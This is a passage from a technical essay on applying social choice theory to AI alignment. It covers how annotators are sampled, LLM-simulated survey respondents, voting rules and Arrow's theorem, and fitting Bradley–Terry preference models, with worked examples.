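A census supplies these numbers for citizens. For a model's users, perhaps only the company could supply them, and for everyone the model affects, probably nobody could. Neither weighting nor MRP corrects for differences within a group. If people over 40 who do online annotation are unusually comfortable with technology, giving them more weight also amplifies that bias.

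### Sampling people and issues together

A developer samples issues as well as people, because annotators see only a fraction of the prompts a model will receive. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) analyses both kinds of sampling with machine learning theory. Each data point is a randomly drawn person's answer on a randomly drawn issue, with important issues more likely to be drawn. The developer then chooses from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of policies, each of which gives an answer on every issue. A policy's score is the share of people who agree with it, averaged over issues.

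For yes-or-no issues, every policy's score in the sample is within $\epsilon$ of its score in the population, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of data points is at least

$$\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $V$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{C}$, the largest number of issues on which the available policies cover every possible combination of answers. The guarantee must hold for all policies at once because the developer will pick the one that did best in the sample, which may have done so by luck. When it holds, the chosen policy's population score is within $2\epsilon$ of the best available, since its sample score may be up to $\epsilon$ too high and the best policy's up to $\epsilon$ too low.

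So halving the error takes about four times as much data, and a more flexible model needs more data in rough proportion to its flexibility. But a developer can't use the formula to decide how many annotators to hire, because Qiu leaves $c$ unspecified and the VC dimension of a large network is likely to exceed the size of any preference dataset. The theorem also assumes that people and issues are drawn afresh for every data point, but in the InstructGPT data the same 40 or so contractors judged tens of thousands of prompts.

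More data doesn't resolve every difficulty. Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for cases with three or more outcomes per issue and no limit on the available policies. In these cases, no method based on such samples can satisfy probabilistic forms of unanimity, convergence, and independence of irrelevant alternatives together. The last condition requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how people rank those two.

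### Replacing people with models

If a language model could answer as people would, developers could avoid most of these costs. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) tested this idea. It used Claude Opus 4.6 with extended profile information to simulate survey respondents as "digital twins", and compared the results with three waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from January to April 2026. Over nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the human ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions.

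| Answer | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |
| Correctly identify a First Amendment right | 52% | 98% |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners who think billionaires are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Approve of Donald Trump's performance as president | 34% | 46% |
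| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

On a question that splits people evenly, a random sample of about 11 people would also be off by 12 points on average. Adding more people would make the human sample more accurate, whereas adding simulated respondents would repeat the model's errors. Those errors averaged 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, and 15.1 points for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. On a subset of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate.

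A developer using the simulated responses on abortion would have estimated the majority view to within two points, but would have concluded that nobody wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases. Nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose. Any voting rule that uses full rankings, or any check on how a policy treats minorities, would therefore rely on data that left out some minorities.

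Pew tested opinions on public affairs, and models may do better at predicting which of two summaries people will prefer. They can also learn from real survey data. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models on interviews and surveys. Their accuracy at predicting individuals' attitudes rose to between 55 and 57 per cent, from between 40 and 45 per cent when they were given only a few examples. But their estimates of how opinion was distributed within groups, which aggregation depends on, barely improved for one model and got slightly worse for the other two. The comparison also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

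These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a model's predictions can improve on a random sample of citizens, because those predictions only supplemented real people's answers. The evidence supports using models to fill gaps in a human sample, with regular checks against people's answers, but not to replace the sample.

### What each kind of question reveals

Once the developer has chosen the people, there is still the form of the question to decide.

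| Format | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two responses a person prefers | How strongly, and views on other responses |
| Full ranking | The order of every response shown | How strongly, and whether any response is acceptable |
| Approval | Which responses a person finds acceptable | The order among those |
| Rating | Order and some indication of strength | Whether two people use the scale in the same way |
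| Best of three | The favourite among three | The order of the other two |

The question format can decide the winner even when nobody's preferences change. In the running example, response A wins under pairwise comparisons. If the same hundred annotators choose the best of three, 40 pick C, 31 pick A and 29 pick B. If they approve two responses each, B comes first with 79 approvals, against 73 for A and 48 for C. Approval results also depend on how many responses each person approves. If everyone approved only their favourite, C would win again.

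Annotators can use ratings to report how strong their preferences are, but they may use the scale differently. If one annotator gives scores from 0 to 100 and another stays between 60 and 70, the first has up to ten times as much influence on a simple average, though both may care equally. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range removes this difference, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care.

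A ranking of many responses contains much more information than a comparison of two, since nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways and a pair in only two. Ranking also takes more effort, and people may be careless about the middle of a long list. For aggregation, the number of answers each person has to give matters more than the choice between rankings and comparisons.

### Why one comparison per person is not enough

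Suppose every prompt offers a more cautious response and a less cautious one. In an indifferent population, everyone picks at random. In a divided population, half the people want caution and half don't, and each person picks their preferred response 90 per cent of the time. If each person answers once, both populations split 50 to 50 on every prompt, however many people answer. The results differ only if each person answers at least two prompts.

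| Answers from the same person | Indifferent population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious response both times | 25% | 41% |
| Cautious response once | 50% | 18% |
| Less cautious response both times | 25% | 41% |

Halpern and colleagues credit this negative result to Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, who proved it for people who choose with Bradley–Terry noise, and to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), which proved it for people who always choose the response they prefer. In both settings, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under some conditions on its structure. The distribution matters to anyone who cares about more than the average. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but many people would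 think the first is fairer.

The second answer is useful only if the dataset records that the same person gave both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that unlabelled binary choices can mix subpopulations so that nobody can separate them later. InstructGPT's rankings gave several linked comparisons from each person, but the standard loss doesn't use the links. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each annotator would be easy and would make this analysis possible later.

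Asking someone the same question twice doesn't show whether they have no preference but must choose, or have a judgement that fluctuates at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that repeated questions can't reveal how many people have no preference. A "neither" option can reveal this, but it doesn't measure persistent disagreement, so a developer needs both the option and the repeated questions. Repeated questions do set an upper limit on the number of people without a preference. Someone who chooses at random will contradict themselves half the time, so if contradictions occur in 10 per cent of repeats, at most 20 per cent of people can be choosing at random. The paper tests its methods only on synthetic data, and a real annotator might press "neither" just to finish sooner.

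Ge and colleagues also have a surprising positive result for single comparisons. They represent each response by $d$ numerical features and each voter by a vector $\theta$ of length 1, which gives the weight the voter puts on each feature. Each voter compares two responses that differ in a random direction $q$. If $Q(q)$ is the share of voters who prefer the response further along $q$, the average voter is

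$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\,Q(q)\,q\,\big], \qquad c_d \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}.$$

To see why, suppose we ask one voter about every direction and average the ones the voter approves of. By symmetry, the components at right angles to $\theta$ cancel, so the average points along $\theta$. A developer needs only the average voter to find the response with the highest average utility.

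This seems to contradict *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which concludes that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous choices, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Suppose that 52 per cent of answers favour A over B. Everyone might prefer A slightly, by 0.08 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Or 60 per cent of people might prefer A by 1.39 and choose it 80 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent prefer B by 2.20 and choose A only 10 per cent of the time. The vote share is the same in both cases, but in the second B has the higher average utility, by 0.05. Ge and colleagues rule out this ambiguity by assuming that every voter's vector has the same length, so that nobody cares more than anyone else overall, and that developers can produce a pair of responses that differ in any direction they choose.

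Neither assumption is realistic for language models, and the method also needs a lot of data. With 4,096 features, a plausible size for a language model's internal representation of text, $1/c_d$ is about 160, so errors in the measured average grow about 160-fold. The corresponding formula for the spread of preferences uses two comparisons per voter and divides by $c_d^2$, which multiplies errors by about 26,000. Ge and colleagues show that a single graded comparison, in which people say whether they *strongly* prefer one response, can also identify the full distribution, provided "strongly" means the same thing to everyone.

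### Best-of-three choices and response times

Asking each person to choose the best of three responses can reveal that two of them appeal to the same people, which pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose that people on average like three responses equally, but two are near-copies, so anyone who likes one also likes the other. Every pairwise contest is 50 to 50, just as it would be if the three were unrelated. When people choose the best of three, about half choose the distinct response and a quarter choose each near-copy, whereas each response would get a third if the three were unrelated.

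In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume more generally that people's utilities for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that pairwise data then can't determine how utilities for different responses are correlated, even with unlimited answers, but best-of-three data can. A system can use these correlations to predict what a person will like from their earlier choices, and the method improved such predictions in tests on several real datasets. The assumption fits poorly when a population is divided into two opposing camps, because a normal distribution has only one peak.

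Response times offer a way to measure intensity without asking anything more. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person's impression of two responses wanders at random while drifting towards the better one at a rate $v$, the difference in utility. The person decides when the impression reaches a threshold $b$ on either side. They choose the first response with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and take an average time of

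$$\frac{b\,\tanh(bv)}{v},$$

which approaches $b^2$ as $v$ approaches zero. With $b = 1$, the indifferent population in the caution example would take 1 unit of time on average, and the divided population, whose members pick their favoured response 90 per cent of the time, would take 0.73. A single timed answer per person is therefore enough to tell the two apart. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice according to how long it took, and prove that the weighted average converges to the population's average preference even if every annotator answers only once.

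The result depends on everyone having the same threshold. An indifferent annotator in a hurry, with a threshold of 0.5, takes 0.25 units on average. An analyst who assumed that $b = 1$ would infer from that time a preference strong enough to produce the same choice more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Reading time is another problem, because annotators may need minutes to read two long responses and only seconds to choose between them. The paper discusses adjustments for both, but its experiments use simulated data and a dataset of choices between rewards at different times, not comparisons of model responses. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet test the method on them.

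## Choosing a voting rule

Even with complete rankings from all hundred annotators, the winning response to the assisted-dying question depends on the voting rule. Different well-known rules elect A, B and C from the same ballots, so the developer has to choose a rule.

### Three winners from one profile

Plurality counts only first places. Response C has 40, A has 31 and B has 29, so C wins.

Instant runoff is single transferable vote with one winner. It eliminates alternatives and transfers their ballots until one alternative holds more than half the ballots. B has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated first. Of its 29 ballots, 21 transfer to A and 8 to C, and A beats C by 52 to 48.

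The Borda rule gives an alternative one point for every alternative below it on every ballot. With three responses, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1:

$$\text{A: } 2(31)+42=104, \qquad \text{B: } 2(29)+50=108, \qquad \text{C: } 2(40)+8=88.$$

B wins.

Copeland's rule scores each alternative by the number of pairwise contests it wins minus the number it loses. A wins both of its contests, B wins one and loses one, and C loses both, so A has the highest score and wins. Margins don't affect the score, so a cycle among three alternatives produces a three-way tie.

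Ranked pairs uses the margins to resolve cycles. It considers the majorities from largest margin to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The running example has no cycle, so the rule accepts all three majorities and ranks the responses A, B, C. In the cyclic version of the profile, where C beats A by 51 to 49, ranked pairs accepts B over C (60 to 40), then A over B (52 to 48). It rejects C over A because that would complete the cycle, so A still wins.

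Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities, where a chain is as strong as its weakest majority. In the cyclic version, the chain from A through B to C has strength 52, while C's direct majority over A has strength 51, so A ranks above C. With more alternatives, the two rules can elect different winners.

Plurality counts only first places, so C wins with 40 annotators, even though 52 rank it last and it would lose to either rival head to head. Borda favours a high average position, so B does well despite having the fewest first places, because only 21 annotators put it last. Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze favour options that win head-to-head contests, and A narrowly wins both of its contests. Instant runoff favours options with enough first places to avoid early elimination and enough transfers to win later. A survived the first round by two ballots, and if it had been eliminated instead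 of B, its ballots would have elected B.

Even with plurality excluded, voting rules can choose different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters (4 ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB, 2 CBA) in which Borda elects C, instant runoff elects A and ranked pairs elects B.

### Properties of the rules

One way to choose without looking at the winner is to decide which properties a rule should have.

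| Property | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland | Ranked pairs, Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: an alternative can't win if everyone prefers the same rival to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority favourite: an alternative that more than half rank first wins | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency: a Condorcet winner wins if there is one | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
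| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two | No | No | No | No | No |
| Independence of clones: adding a near-copy of one alternative doesn't help or hurt the others | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Consistency across merged electorates: an alternative that wins in two separate groups wins when they combine | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
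| Monotonicity: moving the winner up on some ballots can't make it lose | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Majorities.** If 51 people rank the options ABC and 49 rank them BCA, Borda elects B by 149 points to 102, even though more than half rank A first. Instant runoff always elects a majority's favourite but can eliminate a Condorcet winner. This happens in the second profile with the running example's pairwise counts (ABC 12, BAC 40, BCA 8, CAB 40). A still beats both rivals by 52 to 48, but it is eliminated first because it has only 12 first places, and B wins.

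**Irrelevant alternatives.** Suppose five of the eight annotators who rank B, C, A move C to last place. A now beats B by 109 Borda points to 108, although nobody has changed their preference between A and B.

**Clones.** If the model produces a second refusal almost identical to C, C's 40 first places might split 20 and 20, and A would win the plurality vote with 31. Under Borda, a copy can help the original. If a slightly worse copy of A is added and everyone ranks it just below A, A gains a point from each of the 100 ballots and beats B by 204 to 156. Conitzer and colleagues regard resistance to clones as especially important for chatbots, which often produce similar responses. Under instant runoff, the second refusal doesn't change the result, because when one refusal is eliminated, its ballots transfer to the other.

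**Monotonicity.** In the cyclic version of the profile, instant runoff elects C, because eliminating B leaves C ahead of A by 51 to 49. If three of the annotators who rank A, B, C move C from last place to first, A falls to 28 first places and is eliminated instead of B. A's ballots then pass to B, which beats C by 57 to 43, so the added support makes C lose. An annotator would find this hard to accept, as would a developer who wanted to reward responses for improving.

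**Merged electorates.** *Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a short proof that no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee that an alternative winning in two separate groups will also win when the groups merge. Suppose six voters form a cycle, with two each ranking ABC, BCA and CAB. A rule that treats the alternatives equally must call this a tie. In a second group, one voter ranks ABC and two rank BAC, so B is the Condorcet winner. B is therefore among the winners in both groups and should win when they combine. But among all nine voters, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect A. (The full proof covers rules that break the tie in the first group.) If a developer collects votes country by country and uses ranked pairs, which is Condorcet consistent, a response could win in every country and lose overall.

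Donald Saari uses the same idea to argue for Borda over Condorcet. In his view, voters whose rankings form a perfect cycle cancel out, because together they favour no alternative over another. The running example contains eight such triples (8 ABC, 8 BCA, 8 CAB). Without those 24 annotators, B beats A by 40 to 36 and C by 44 to 32, so A's claim to win depends entirely on annotators who Saari thinks cancel out. A defender of Condorcet can reply that they cancel out only if C is a serious option. When the choice is between A and B, 16 of the 24 prefer A, and there is no obvious reason to ignore them.

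Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more alternatives, every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes gives a group of voters a better result if they don't vote.

### Arrow's theorem

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the only property in the table that every rule lacks, and Arrow's theorem explains why. The theorem concerns rules that produce a collective ranking. Suppose that a finite number of people, at least two, each rank three or more alternatives, with ties allowed. The conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, are:

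- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule accepts every possible profile.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the result ranks $x$ above $y$.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If everyone ranks $x$ against $y$ the same way in two profiles, the two results also order $x$ and $y$ the same way.
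- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. One way to prove this is to assume the first four and show that some voter must be a dictator. A group is *decisive* for A over B if the result ranks A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A and everyone outside it prefers B. The group of all voters is decisive by unanimity.

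A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for A over B, its members rank A first, B second and C third, and everyone else puts B first and orders A and C as they like. The collective ranking puts A above B because the group is decisive, and B above C because everyone agrees on that, so it must put A above C. Since people outside the group could order A and C either way, independence implies that the group is also decisive for A over C. Repeating the argument extends this power to all other pairs.

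Any decisive group of two or more people also contains a smaller decisive group. Divide the group in two and consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part of the group | A, B, C |
| The rest of the group | B, C, A |
| Everyone outside the group | C, A, B |

The whole group prefers B to C, so the result ranks B above C. If the result also ranks A above C, the people in the first row are decisive, because only they prefer A to C. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so B is above A. Only the people in the second row prefer B to A, so they are decisive. Either way, a smaller group has all the power. Repeating the division eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

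Majority voting fails because it can produce a Condorcet cycle, as it does for the profile in the table. The theorem extends this difficulty to every rule that compares alternatives two at a time and always returns a ranking.

### Whether the theorem rules out democratic alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI systems democratically. It also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to argue that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible.

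The claim about uniqueness is true, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, because the running example already shows that reasonable rules elect different winners. Mishra gives another example, in which 30 per cent of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and the remaining 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. According to Mishra, plurality selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. By the usual definitions, plurality selects output 2, with 45 per cent, and majority rule selects nothing, because the majorities form a cycle. The error doesn't affect the policy conclusion. Two companies could collect identical votes and train different models from them, so Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model's documentation, which would be easy and useful whatever one thinks of the theorem.

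Arrow's theorem rules out democratic alignment only if all five of its conditions are essential to democracy, and there are good reasons to give up at least one. RLHF already gives one up. Its scores always form a ranking and no annotator is a dictator, but under ideal conditions the scores follow the Borda rule, which violates independence. Whether a model learns to prefer A to B can therefore depend on which other responses the annotators saw.

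**Dropping independence** is the usual way to avoid the theorem's impossibility result, and Conitzer and colleagues consider it the theorem's general lesson. The condition's name makes it sound more reasonable than it is. In the 2000 United States presidential election, it would require the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. If many voters place C between A and B, that is some evidence of how far apart they think A and B are, and Borda uses it. However, Borda voters can help their favourite by insincerely ranking its main rival last. Giving up part of the social-ordering condition works less well. Allan Gibbard showed that if collective indifference need not be transitive, the remaining conditions lead to an oligarchy in which each member can veto any collective preference.

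The theorem does not apply to **restricted preferences**. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the alternatives lie on a line and each person likes an alternative less the further it is from their favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters and strict single-peaked preferences, majorities never form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other alternative. The three responses seem to lie on such a line, running from A, which answers, through B, which gives both sides, to C, which declines. Seventy-nine of the hundred annotators fit it. If they were the only voters, B would beat A by 48 to 31 and C by 60 to 19. The other 21 rank C, A, B, putting the middle response last, and their votes make A the Condorcet winner. Real responses also differ in length, tone and accuracy, so a single line will rarely fit this well. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies such restrictions to AI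 benchmarks, with performance measures in place of voters, and this may be a more promising use because developers can choose the measures.

**Cardinal information** records how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. Arrow excluded it because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If the ratings are comparable, the average rating meets all five conditions. Independence then requires that the order of two alternatives depend only on their own ratings. But using ratings doesn't produce a unique rule either. Suppose five people rate A 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, rate B 3, 3, 0, 3, 0 and rate C 1, 2, 3, 4, 2. A has the highest average, B has the highest median, and C beats each of the others three votes to two.

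The theorem does not rule out **lotteries** because it applies only to deterministic rules, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out. The simplest lottery draws one annotator at random and adopts that person's ranking. A then has a 52 per cent chance of ranking above B, regardless of where anyone ranks C, and nobody is a dictator in advance. But this lottery puts C first 40 per cent of the time, although a majority prefers each of the others to C. Maximal lotteries avoid that result.

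Developers can also work around Sen's theorem, which concerns private matters such as the colour of one's own walls. It shows that no rule can give at least two people each the final say over such a matter and also respect unanimity for every preference profile. Mishra's example doesn't show this conflict. One person ranks three outputs 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. If the first decides between outputs 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3, the result is output 2, which violates no unanimous preference. The conflict would appear if the second person ranked them 1, 2, 3, because both would then prefer output 1 to output 2. Even then, the conflict depends on people caring about each other's private choices. A model that adapts to each user can respect private preferences if the developer accepts that it will sometimes override a shared wish about what other users see. Mishra's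 proposal to align models to particular groups is a partial step towards this.

Conitzer and colleagues therefore treat the impossibility results as a reason to use social choice theory. They argue that it would make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and make feedback on factual questions more accurate. Without it, they argue, developers will repeat mistakes that theorists understood long ago. One proposal is to have a jury rank the responses to each prompt, combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule, and train the reward model on the result. The developer can then state the rule and defend it. This is easy to add to existing training, but a jury of five costs about five times as much per prompt as the single annotator that InstructGPT usually relied on. Theirs is also a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show that the resulting models would be better.

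The proposal works for a short list of responses but not for whole models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) suggests describing models by their impact instead of their weights, which makes existing social choice results easier to apply.

### Picking a rule in practice

The developer should commit to a voting rule, including how it breaks ties, before seeing the votes. Otherwise people can give principled-sounding arguments for the rule that gives the result they want, such as plurality for refusals or Borda for balance. According to studies that Berker and colleagues cite, voters often prefer whichever rule helps their favourite, and social choice theorists don't agree on a best rule.

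The form of the data may narrow the choice. Pairwise counts are enough for Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze if they cover every pair. They aren't enough for plurality or instant runoff, because the two profiles with identical pairwise counts have different winners under both rules (C and B under plurality, A and B under instant runoff).

After that, the choice depends on what the result is for. If the votes are evidence of a fact, the developer should use the rule that fits the annotators' errors, such as Kemeny under Mallows noise. If the alternatives are samples from a model, near-copies are likely, so ranked pairs or Schulze is safer than Borda. If separate groups will vote and expect any result they all share to hold when their votes are combined, Borda is safer than ranked pairs. When voters must also trust the count, a rule they can check by hand has an advantage that is not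 in the table.

A developer who still can't decide can let the data choose, using Berker and colleagues' procedure for finding the rule that is most stable across random halves of the voters. For rules that award points by position, its choice in the running example is easy to estimate. Let $D$ be the difference between two responses' total points, and let $S$ be the sum over annotators of the squared difference in the points each gives them. Two random halves then put the responses in opposite orders with probability of about

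$$2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|D|}{\sqrt{S}}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The table includes veto, which elects the response with the fewest last places.

| Rule | A and B | A and C | B and C | Expected disagreements | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | C |
| Borda | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | B |
| Veto | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | B |

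Of these three rules, the procedure selects veto by a wide margin, and B wins. The annotators agree most clearly on what they like least, since 52 rank C last, against 27 for A and 21 for B. But although veto is the most stable rule here, it discards most of what the annotators reported, including that 40 of them ranked C first.

Berker and colleagues tested the procedure on 25 instant-runoff elections in American cities. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves across the random splits. Which rule did so varied between elections, and instant runoff was sometimes the least consistent rule tested. For telescope proposals, averaging reviewers' scores was more consistent than taking the highest or the lowest.

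The procedure can be combined with a choice of properties. If every rule on the list is Condorcet-consistent, the combined method is too, and the same holds for respecting unanimity. Monotonicity doesn't carry over, because moving a response up on some ballots can change which rule the procedure picks. The developer also has to fix the list of rules in advance, since whoever draws it up can still influence the winner.

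## Fitting a model of preferences and predicting missing votes

A voting rule needs everyone's votes, but each annotator sees only a few responses, and nobody has voted on responses that a model has not yet written. Developers therefore fit a statistical model of preferences to the comparisons they have and use it to predict the missing ones.

### Random utility models

Most of these models assume that a person forms a fresh impression of each alternative and chooses the one that makes the best impression. The impression of alternative $i$ is

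$$U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s_i$ is a fixed score and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. This is a *random utility model*. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every alternative, the chance that someone prefers $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference $s_i - s_j$. The shape of the noise determines the formula.

Louis Thurstone's model, from 1927, uses normal noise. If each alternative's noise has a variance of one half, the difference between two impressions has a variance of 1, and

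$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi(s_i - s_j).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution that makes the formula logistic. Writing $\lambda_i = e^{s_i}$ for the *strength* of alternative $i$,

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. A person picks the best of all $m$ alternatives, then the best of those that remain, and so on, so the chance of the ranking $1, 2, \dots, m$ is

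$$\prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\lambda_{k+1}+\dots+\lambda_m}.$$

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models usually give similar predictions. If people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time and B to C 60 per cent of the time, Thurstone predicts that A beats C 82.3 per cent of the time and Bradley–Terry 81.8 per cent. They differ more on rare events. If both figures were 99 per cent, C would beat A about once in 10,000 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 600,000 under Thurstone.

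Annotators sometimes call a comparison a tie. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side. Roger Davidson's version of Bradley–Terry, from 1970, gives ties a probability of their own:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}.$$

The constant $\nu$ is the odds of a tie between two equally strong alternatives. With $\nu = 0.25$, two such alternatives tie 20 per cent of the time, and two alternatives tie 13 per cent of the time if one is nine times as strong as the other.

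### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose that annotators have compared three responses, some pairs more often than others.

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | A won 30, B won 10 |
| B and C | 20 | B won 12, C won 8 |
| A and C | 10 | A won 8, C won 2 |

The raw win rates are misleading here because B faced A, the strongest response, twice as often as it faced C. B won 37 per cent of its comparisons and C won 33 per cent, which makes them look almost equal. A fitted model corrects for the strength of the opponents each response faced.

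The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of strengths that makes these results most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that each response's expected number of wins must equal its actual number, $W_i$. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, the condition is

$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

No general formula solves these equations, but Ernst Zermelo found a simple procedure in 1929. Guess the strengths, then calculate new ones from

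$$\lambda_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)},$$

and repeat. A won 38 comparisons in total, B won 22 and C won 10. Starting with every strength at 1, the first round gives

$$\lambda_A = \frac{38}{\frac{40}{2}+\frac{10}{2}} = 1.520, \qquad \lambda_B = \frac{22}{\frac{40}{2}+\frac{20}{2}} = 0.733, \qquad \lambda_C = \frac{10}{\frac{10}{2}+\frac{20}{2}} = 0.667.$$

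The second round uses these values. For A, the sums of strengths are now 1.520 + 0.733 = 2.253 and 1.520 + 0.667 = 2.187, so

$$\lambda_A = \frac{38}{\frac{40}{2.253}+\frac{10}{2.187}} = 1.702.$$

| Round | $\lambda_A$ | $\lambda_B$ | $\lambda_C$ | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.520 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 67.5% | 69.5% | 52.4% |
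| 2 | 1.702 | 0.687 | 0.530 | 71.3% | 76.2% | 56.4% |
| 3 | 1.790 | 0.663 | 0.478 | 73.0% | 78.9% | 58.1% |
| Limit | 1.880 | 0.637 | 0.435 | 74.7% | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Data | | | | 75% | 80% | 60% |

Only the ratios between strengths matter. B's strength is 1.46 times C's, a wider gap than their win rates suggest. The model can also predict quantities that nobody measured. For example, under Plackett–Luce, these strengths imply that 38 per cent of people would rank A first, B second and C third.

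Statisticians now call Zermelo's procedure a *minorisation–maximisation* algorithm. The term $-\log(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$ makes the log-likelihood awkward to maximise because it ties the strengths together. In each round, the algorithm replaces this term with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate and lies below it everywhere else. The simplified function is easy to maximise because it splits into a separate problem for each alternative, and the solution is Zermelo's formula. The log-likelihood never falls from one round to the next, because it equals the simplified function at the current estimate and is at least as high everywhere else.

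Zermelo's procedure can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equations into

$$\lambda_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\lambda_j/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. If we update the strengths one at a time, two rounds of this formula bring all three predictions in the example within 0.2 percentage points of their limits. The rounds in the table need seven. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's formula took 12 rounds on average and Zermelo's took 1,270. It was also faster on every real dataset he tried, though by as little as a factor of three. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the faster formula is always preferable.

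A is 4.3 times as strong as C, which means that the odds of someone choosing A over C are 4.3 to 1, not that A is 4.3 times as good. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point against a 2018 project by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient and used the resulting scores to break ties over who should receive a transplant. If 90 per cent of people would treat a younger patient before an older one, it doesn't follow that society values the younger patient's treatment nine times as much.

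### When no finite estimate exists

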